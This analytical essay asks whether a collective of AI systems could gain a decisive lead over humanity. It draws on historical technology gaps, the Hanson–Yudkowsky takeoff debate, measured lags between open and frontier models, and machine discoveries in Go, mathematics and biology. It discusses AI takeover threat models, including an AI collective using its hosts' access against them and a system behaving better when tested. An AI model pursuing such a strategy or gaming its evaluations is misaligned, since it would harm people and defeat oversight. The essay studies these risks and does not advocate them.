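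The most important difference is that humans build the AI systems they will meet. Developers can choose what a system learns, test it in many simulated situations before releasing it, read records of what it does, and start again with a different system if they dislike the results. The Aztecs could do none of this with Cortés. These powers help only if people use them well, and a system that recognised the tests could behave better in them than it would elsewhere, but even imperfect tests give developers an advantage the Aztecs lacked.

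Because people build AI systems, they also give those systems access. The Spaniards had to talk their way into Moctezuma's palace, but companies invite AI agents to write their software and run their machines. A collective could therefore start with the kind of access that took Cortés months to gain, and with far more detailed knowledge of its hosts than he had.

An AI collective would also depend on its human hosts more than the Spaniards depended on theirs. Cortés could disable his own ships and march inland because his men could eat local food, which a few thousand allies could supply. Ships later brought more men and horses from Cuba and Spain, which the Aztecs could not reach. An AI collective needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips from power stations and factories that people run. Unless it had machines that could do that work, it would need enough people on its side to keep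 its hardware running.

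## Technological leads that lasted and leads that closed

The four leads in the table lasted for very different lengths of time, largely because the weaker side could get the technology more easily in some cases than in others. The Mapuche stayed independent partly because they got hold of the Spaniards' horses and learned to fight on horseback. Since then, states with inferior weapons have bought better ones, copied them, stolen the designs or hired people who knew how to make them. An AI collective's lead would meet the condition of exclusion only if humans could do none of these things in time.

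| Lead | Size at first | How the weaker side could get the technology | How long the lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain over the Mahdist state in Sudan, 1898 | About 250 Mahdists died for every soldier on the British side | Capture of older guns, with little trade | Until the state fell in 1899 |
| Italy over Ethiopia, 1896 | Small, since both armies had modern rifles | Purchase from rival European countries | Mostly gone by 1896, but large again by 1935 |
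| Western navies over Japan, 1853 | Japan had no steam warships | Purchase, foreign teachers and then its own shipyards | About 50 years |
| The United States over the Soviet Union in atomic bombs, 1945 | Complete | Espionage and its own research | Four years |

### Omdurman and Adwa

On 2 September 1898, between 35,000 and 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state attacked a British and Egyptian army of 25,800 outside Omdurman, on the Nile. The British and Egyptians had magazine rifles, machine guns, artillery and gunboats. They killed about 12,000 Mahdists and wounded 13,000, while fewer than 50 of their own soldiers died. Nearly half of those died in a single cavalry charge, which brought the two sides close enough to use swords and spears.

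The Mahdists knew about modern guns and had captured some, but they had no way to keep up with newer ones. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, and took its rifles and artillery. By 1898 those rifles were old, and Mahdist workshops made poor ammunition for them. Egypt and Italy held the Red Sea ports through which newer weapons could have come.

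The guns alone would not have caused so many casualties. The Mahdists' ruler sent his men across open ground in daylight, which suited the defenders well. The British commander, Herbert Kitchener, had also spent more than two years moving his army up the Nile and had built a railway across the desert to supply it.

Ethiopia had better access to weapons. At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, Emperor Menelik II led roughly 100,000 men, most of them with rifles, against an Italian army of about 17,700. His army killed about 6,000 on the Italian side and probably lost about as many. Menelik had bought rifles from French and Russian suppliers, and Italy itself had sent him thousands in the 1880s, when it wanted him as an ally. The colonial powers had agreed in Brussels in 1890 to restrict sales of modern guns to much of Africa, but Italy's rivals had their own reasons to arm Ethiopia.

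Menelik also outnumbered the Italians by more than five to one, and the Italian columns lost touch with one another in the mountains, so the rifles don't explain the whole difference from Omdurman. Buying rifles did not enable Ethiopia to make them. When Italy invaded again in 1935, with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, it took the capital in seven months. People who could use an AI collective's designs but couldn't produce the next ones themselves would be in a similar position.

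### Japan's fifty years

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Tokyo with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Almost 52 years later, in May 1905, a Japanese fleet destroyed most of a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic to the Tsushima Strait. More than 4,000 Russians died, while Japan lost just over 100 men and three torpedo boats.

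Japan first learned Western technology from books. Before Perry arrived, engineers in the domain of Saga had used a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. Dutch officers taught steam navigation at Nagasaki from 1855, and after 1868 a new government hired thousands of foreign engineers, officers and teachers and sent students abroad. It also bought what Japan could not yet make. All four Japanese battleships at Tsushima in 1905 came from British shipyards, and Japan started building its first large battleship of its own only that year.

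Western countries allowed this because they competed for Japan's business, and Britain also wanted an ally against Russia. But buying alone was not enough. In 1894 China had two battleships, bought from Germany, that were more powerful than any Japanese ship, but it lost its war with Japan because its navy was badly supplied and organised. Japan also needed half a century to catch up, and no Western power tried to conquer it in that time.

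### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans had expected their monopoly to last longer. In a report dated three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts still thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953.

Spies explain part of the difference. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, and even with the stolen design they still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took the longest. A stolen AI model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design,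 since a thief with the weights and enough computers can run it at once.

The monopoly did not bring world domination, partly because the United States had so few bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not force a surrender, and that Soviet troops could still advance into western Europe.

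One reader of KatjaGrace's post thought the United States could have dominated the world by striking in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The committee's findings support the second reader. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do.

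The United States had more than 1,000 nuclear bombs by 1953. If the Soviet Union had not tested its first bomb until then, the Americans might have been able to destroy it as a military power, whether or not they would have chosen to. But the American monopoly ended before they had built a large arsenal, so its length mattered less than how much they could build in that time.

### When a few months might be enough

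In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that rival countries usually reached the major strategic technologies of the twentieth century within a few months or years of each other. He thinks spying and better communication might shorten these lags, but that some lag would normally remain because one project has better staff or happens to choose the right approach. He argues that even a lead of ordinary length could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

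If a system went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one started. If this took decades, several projects would go through it together, and if it took months or a few years, either could happen. Bostrom expects rapid improvement to come after what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. KatjaGrace points out that until then most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that rivals would improve at a similar rate.

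A simple formula shows how speed and lag combine. If capability doubles every $T$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$R = 2^{L/T}.$$

The table takes a lag of four months, close to the current lag of open-weight models behind the best released ones.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
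| Month | 16 times |
| Week | About 170,000 times |

A project with a four-month lead could make Christiano's 10,000-fold jump only if its productivity doubled about every nine days. A much richer project would need a hundredfold jump, which means doubling every 18 days. Nobody has measured productivity growth close to either rate. These rates are not strict minimums, though, because the conquistadors won without outproducing their opponents.

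The formula uses a fixed lag, but the lag could change. Followers could catch up by using their own improving systems, or by using the leader's systems to design better ones. A leader whose software doubled in capability every week would also have to wait for factories, as the Americans did when they built their arsenal.

Christiano describes another way to gain a decisive lead. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% if everyone realised at once that AI research capacity was worth more than anything else. The realisation would have to be a surprise, or others would buy such capacity in advance. Governments and investors are now competing for AI hardware, so such a surprise seems less likely than it did in 2014.

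### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated Bostrom's question in 2008. According to Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the debate took place mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias and was partly about how likely a very fast takeoff, or "FOOM", was. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it again in person in 2011. Both thought machines might one day speed up progress enormously, but they disagreed about whether that would happen inside one system or across the whole economy.

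Hanson's best argument comes from economic history. The first modern humans replaced their rivals almost completely. Farmers replaced some hunter-gatherers and taught others, and industry spread from Britain largely through trade and imitation, so the gains from each transition were more widely shared than those from the last. He expected intelligence to depend on many small improvements and much accumulated knowledge, more than one project could produce. He therefore expected a project that traded its innovations to overtake one that kept them secret, and he thought innovations that weren't sold would leak.

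Yudkowsky argued that human and chimpanzee brains are broadly similar in design, yet a modest improvement gave humans enormously more power, and humans never traded that improvement with chimpanzees. An AI that could redesign itself might go further, because each improvement would help it find the next, whereas human researchers still work with the same brains as their ancestors. He later argued that even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country does not keep pulling further ahead because discoveries soon cross borders. But an AI's discoveries about its own workings might stay inside it, and might be useless to a rival system of a different design.

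So far, the competition between companies looks more like what Hanson expected than like the runaway lead Yudkowsky had in mind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In October the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 169, and Google's best scored 166. A month later Anthropic took a clear lead when its Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

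Innovations have leaked, too. Researchers change employers and publish papers, and a company can train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its charge that Chinese firms were illicitly distilling American models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (a Japanese article whose title says that over 60% of the AI models companies use are now Chinese). Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it works even though, as Yudkowsky rightly said, different systems can't simply exchange what is inside them.

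Yudkowsky also better predicted how AI would be built. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts and rules by hand, whereas today's best models rely on general learning methods. Yudkowsky has admitted, though, that neural networks improved much earlier and faster than he had argued to Hanson.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. A reader objected that if Hanson had been right, whoever could spend the most on hardware would have the best models, whereas any company with good researchers could raise enough money. This objection is less convincing now because, as Bogaart and colleagues report, the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and few companies can afford to keep up.

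The main disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky remains open, because Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once a system could improve itself without people, and Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI did none of its research without people. Hanson would predict several years of close competition, but those years could also come before the takeoff Yudkowsky feared. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why this matters. In a gradual takeoff, people have time to test weaker systems, and competition among many companies and governments decides the outcome, whereas a sudden takeoff gives people little warning.

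### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured lag is between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models. This lag is the time before almost anyone with the hardware can run a model as good as an earlier leader.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than the current best open-weight model. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but each score has a margin of error. Epoch therefore resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Had Epoch required a higher score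 outright, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found that it was about as good at hacking as a model from four months earlier, but only as good overall as one from six months earlier.

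Newer results are mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the best open model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a much shorter lag on a general index. The best open model was 93 days behind on 3 December, up from 64 days at its release a month earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

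| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | General ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
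| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | General index | 2 months at release |

These figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *how far behind are open models* uses private tests to estimate that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. The comparisons also include only released models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, American companies very probably have far better models in-house and take months to release them, and Chinese companies use those months to catch up. An AI collective inside one of the leading companies would have access to that company's unreleased models, so its lead over the public would be longer than any of these figures.

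### What a lag in months means for people

All of these measures compare AI systems with one another, not with unaided humans. If AI systems surpass the best people at some task and people don't improve, the human lag grows by one day every day. A short lag between AI systems therefore helps people only if they control the systems that are catching up. If those systems sided with the leading systems, as Karnofsky supposes, the lag between them would be irrelevant to the conflict.

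Models that trail the leaders can be useful when people control them. @IT reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked leading closed models for help during a cyberattack. Those models refused because of their safeguards, so the company defended itself with an open-weight GLM model.

A lag of fixed length also means a wider gap in ability when progress is faster. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, when the leader can do a ten-hour task, a follower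 4.4 months behind can do one of about 5.7 hours. If the length doubled every month, the same follower could do a task of only about half an hour.

Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster, with a doubling every 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in less than a year. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag had grown slightly, from three months in the years before October 2025 to four in early 2026, so Mozilla's rates are a weak basis for a forecast.

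Some abilities arrive suddenly, so a model only a few months behind can fail where a newer one succeeds. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take control of a well-protected simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, succeeded in every run it completed. A real company might have stopped the attack, since the simulated network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

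Groups that catch up in model quality may still lack the hardware to run as many copies. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, which few people own. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If both countries used all of that hardware to run the same model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies.

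## Go, mathematics and an enzyme: what humans take from machine discoveries

A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power could still use what the leader's systems discover, if its people can obtain and understand the discoveries. AI systems have already found things that nobody knew in Go, chess and mathematics, and perhaps in biology. Each field has some record of what people learned from the machines and could do with it.

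### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a person would choose about once in 10,000 times, and some commentators thought the move was a mistake. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that a successor trained only by playing against itself had beaten that version 100 games to none.

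In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) measured how this affected human play, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move she made and after the move it rated best. If her move left her a 46% chance and the program's move would have left her 50%, she lost four percentage points. The program simulated 58 billion positions, about 10,000 for each move.

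Human play in Go had improved little for decades, then improved markedly once superhuman programs existed. Players also made more novel moves, meaning moves that departed from every earlier recorded game, and these were better than novel moves had been before. These results may overstate the improvement because a superhuman program rated the moves, so a player who imitated its style would score well even where an older style worked just as well against people. But the program is so much stronger than any person that its ratings are probably the best available.

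In an earlier paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Shin and other colleagues linked the timing of the improvement to free programs such as Leela Zero, which show a player the continuations they expect, rather than to AlphaGo's published games alone. Players learned most once they could analyse their own positions with a strong program at home. An AI collective that published its results but kept its systems private would therefore teach people less.

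Better human play has not threatened the machines. Chess ratings show why. A player whose rating is $D$ points below her opponent's can expect to score, per game,

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}.$$

The best programs are rated around 3,600 and the best people around 2,850, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings come from games against different opponents. With a rating gap of 750, a champion would score about 1.3 points in a hundred games against the program. If she learned enough from it to gain 50 rating points, which is a lot at that level, she would score about 1.7.

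People have since beaten a superhuman Go program with help from another machine. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest free Go programs. It won over 97% of its games by getting KataGo to lose a large group of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help. People can therefore use one machine's discovery to beat another machine that is normally far better than they are. But the researchers needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and people would not have a copy of a collective's systems if it kept their weights private.

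### What four grandmasters learned

Go players worked out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, and discarded any that human games already explained well.

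Four top grandmasters each solved puzzles that illustrated the new ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried fresh puzzles on the same ideas. All four did better on the second set. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Even if each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

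The way the ideas were chosen limits the result more than the number of players does. Schut and colleagues discarded any idea that a second network could not learn from examples, so their experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much of it they can learn. Most of the program's lead over people may come from ideas that nobody could teach this way, or from calculation alone.

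### 722 manuscripts

A mathematical proof is written for others to read, so mathematics should be the easiest field for people to share in. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that they have an open-source licence, so anyone may read and use them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

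Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted what was in the release.

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems covered by the release | 372 |
| Problems it claims to solve fully | 63%, or about 234 |
| Problems it claims to solve in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results with a complete machine-checked proof | 42%, or about 156 |
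| Manuscripts withdrawn within days | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised within days | 14 |

The machine-checked proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) also puts the share of results checked this way at 42%, citing OpenAI's own notes, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. By either figure, more than half of the results rely on people to find any mistakes.

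OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts a day after publishing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

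The fact that only three of the 722 were withdrawn is weak evidence that the rest are right, because mathematicians had not studied them all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

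The manuscripts also depend on one another. One of them claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed either. If each of the three parts had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole proof would have only a 73% chance.

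### What a machine check leaves to people

The best-confirmed major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The model's 199-page proof rules out zeros in a region where mathematicians had been able to rule out almost none. The Lean version states the theorem in nine lines, using a standard definition of the function. A specialist can check that those lines state the intended theorem and rely on the computer to check the proof.

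In September OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the code, written in the proof-checking language Lean, does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. Anyone who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true would have studied a proof that no computer had checked.

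The physicists who examined another result could vouch for its truth without following the argument. In October OpenAI said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed in November that the Lean code addresses the right problem. But according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

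AI is making it much faster to check proofs. Quanta reports that in September a large group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and that two months later the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math has also translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a human proof of tens of thousands of pages. In the process it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Even if people never prove another theorem with AI, they can learn from this work which of their own results to trust.

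AI reviewers that read proofs written in ordinary language are less reliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a reviewing system called OSVerify, which found a real mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. In another case, twelve rounds of checks by Claude and OpenAI models found nothing wrong with a draft proof. OSVerify then found an error in it using GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than one of the models that had missed it. As the formula for correlated errors predicts, repeated checks help little if the reviewers all overlook the same things.

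Reading the manuscripts now takes longer than producing them. If a specialist needs a month to understand one manuscript properly, all 722 would take 60 years of work, which a few hundred mathematicians could share and finish in a few months. At three hours per result, one copy of ChatGPT Pro running continuously would produce the 372 results in 47 days, not counting failures and the few results that took much longer. An operator could run a hundred copies and produce another release within a day, months before the mathematicians finished reading the first.

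Some of the manuscripts are unreadable even to experts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thought the ones he saw credited other authors better than earlier AI papers had. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) begins to sort through the release for lemmas and methods that people could reuse, but does not certify that the proofs are right. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, and it asked outside experts to write the explanations for two of its later results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science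 and physics*, one group of these experts includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis that the model is said to have refuted.

None of this delays a machine. Four other manuscripts in the release already cite the result on the zeta function, and a system that accepts Lean's checks can build on a theorem as soon as the code runs. People can do that too, since they can use a theorem without reading its proof. But if most new theorems rested on others whose proofs nobody had read, people would increasingly know the results without understanding the methods, and would need the machine to take the next step.

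### From theorems to technology

Few of these results have practical benefits yet. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the theorem on the zeta function, because the algorithms it would give a firmer theoretical basis already have fast alternatives. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that the Yang–Mills proof was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work.

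Algorithms look more promising, since software needs no factory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on Lance Fortnow's site, lists a claimed new method for the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. For a list of $n$ numbers, the classic method takes about $2^{0.5n}$ steps and the new one about $2^{0.49n}$. This is a major theoretical advance, but it only halves the work for a list of 100 numbers. If each step of the new method took ten times as long, it would be faster only above about 330 numbers, where it would need roughly $2^{163}$ steps, more than any computer could finish. Other results in the release may be more useful, but this example shows why we can learn little about technology from a list of solved problems.

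Another of Witten's remarks supports the argument from numbers. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers, developed in the 1980s. Witten saw complexity as the only real obstacle in that programme, and said that "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. A collective can supply ten such researchers, or even ten thousand. Witten thinks the second half of the Yang–Mills problem is far off because it lacks such groundwork.

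### An enzyme and four years of earlier work

In biology, the chain also includes a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first finding of the company's new biology group. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a string of short repeats next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic says its researchers gave only the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments.

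The company estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months. If the expert took ten 40-hour weeks, for example, that would be 400 hours of work, compared with nearly 20,000 for the agents if all of them ran throughout. The agents would then have worked about 50 hours for every hour the expert worked. They were faster, but they used a lot of computation, and the task was easy to divide.

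The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had worked on the system for four years without publishing, had shared its research with Claude, and considered the new finding a match for its own. This does not establish that Claude got the idea from the team. For that, Anthropic would probably have had to train Claude on those conversations, and two groups that search the same databases can notice the same pattern. A team at Stanford had independently described a comparable system, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at its centre.

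Neither account shows people being shut out of the discovery. If the Copenhagen account is right in full, knowledge passed from people to the machine, and the machine's owner published first. If the agents found the system independently, they took 21 hours to reach a point that specialists had also reached, and both then needed laboratory work. The episode does show that researchers can be shut out in another way, when they discuss unpublished findings with the model of a company that competes in their field.

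Nobody knows what the enzyme system does. Early experiments suggested that people might be able to direct it at a chosen stretch of DNA, as they can with CRISPR, but other scientists had not reviewed the results. Judging by CRISPR's history, any practical use could be many years away. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987, showed in 2007 that they help bacteria fight viruses, and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012. A regulator first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023.

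AI might have saved most of the first 25 of those 36 years, when the main obstacle was that few people understood what the repeats were for. It could have saved much less of the last 11. Doctors first gave patients that medicine in 2019 and then had to wait to see whether they stayed well. A collective that wanted to use such a discovery against people could skip the trials, but not the experiments that show whether it works at all.

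### Research without an answer key

The mathematicians' problems and the DNA search both came with a clear idea of what would count as a find, which open-ended research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

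Two cases judged by people with their own answers in mind are weak evidence, and newer models have come out since. But they do suggest a difference from mathematics, where Lean can reject invalid proofs. In open-ended research, somebody has to judge which results matter, and in this test people still did that better than the agents.

### People with AI tools

Katja Grace argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that it is unfair to compare AI with unaided humans, because the humans an AI system meets will have the best tools of the day, including AI. She wrote that an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022.

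In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no reason to treat biology as a limit on human ability, since technology lets us do vastly more than people could in prehistory, though our biology has changed little. They regard chess as a special case because it depends almost entirely on speed of calculation. In most work that matters, they expect people with tools to stay close to the best possible performance, since much of the remaining error comes from the world's unpredictability.

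For predicting elections or running a company this is plausible. Mathematics has turned out to be more like chess than their argument suggests, although in mathematics, as in chess, nobody has to wait for real-world results. The October release also shows how the human partner's role can shrink. A person who neither chooses the problem nor follows the proof adds little to the tool, and Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions and suspected that the model had generated them.

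In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the picture of humans and AI as two sides. They compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A buyer can learn from the price of tin that it has become scarce without learning why, and a model similarly gives its user a compressed version of what millions of people have written. On this view, a model's knowledge is human knowledge in a more convenient form, so the idea of shutting humans out of it makes little sense.

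Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that large AI models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them larger would not change this. New proofs of open problems are hard to fit into that description, since nobody had written them down. But the description fits some of their content. The proof about the zeta function works largely by making two existing methods compatible, and Farrell and colleagues did foresee that models might find patterns across human knowledge that no single person could see.

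They also argue that people who produce information and people who distribute it always need each other and always have opposing interests, and this point has held up better. A few companies own the largest models, and one of them, OpenAI, decided which mathematics to publish and when. It chose to release the 722 manuscripts under an open licence and to keep the Yang–Mills proof secret.

### Whether people keep learning

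People with AI tools can keep pace only if they still know enough to use them well. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people gradually come to know too little to do so. To make good decisions, people need general knowledge, such as how financial markets behave, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they plan to retire. They usually acquire both together, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge available to others, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum.

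An AI system that gives excellent personal advice removes the reason to learn. Each user is better off, but fewer people post solutions, and general knowledge goes out of date. General knowledge also makes learning worthwhile, so once it falls below a certain point, it can keep falling until nobody understands enough to apply the advice. In the model, more accurate AI therefore helps people up to a point and then makes them worse off. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest temporarily banning such systems to let public knowledge recover, then permanently capping their accuracy.

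A cap of this kind seems hard to enforce and harder to defend to a patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis. The model also gives AI a limited role. If AI adds to general knowledge, collapse becomes less likely, though knowledge still erodes unless AI's contribution is very large. The mathematics of October 2026 suggests that AI's contribution could be that large in some fields. Activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow has fallen, which fits the theory, but a drop in public questions doesn't show that programmers know less.

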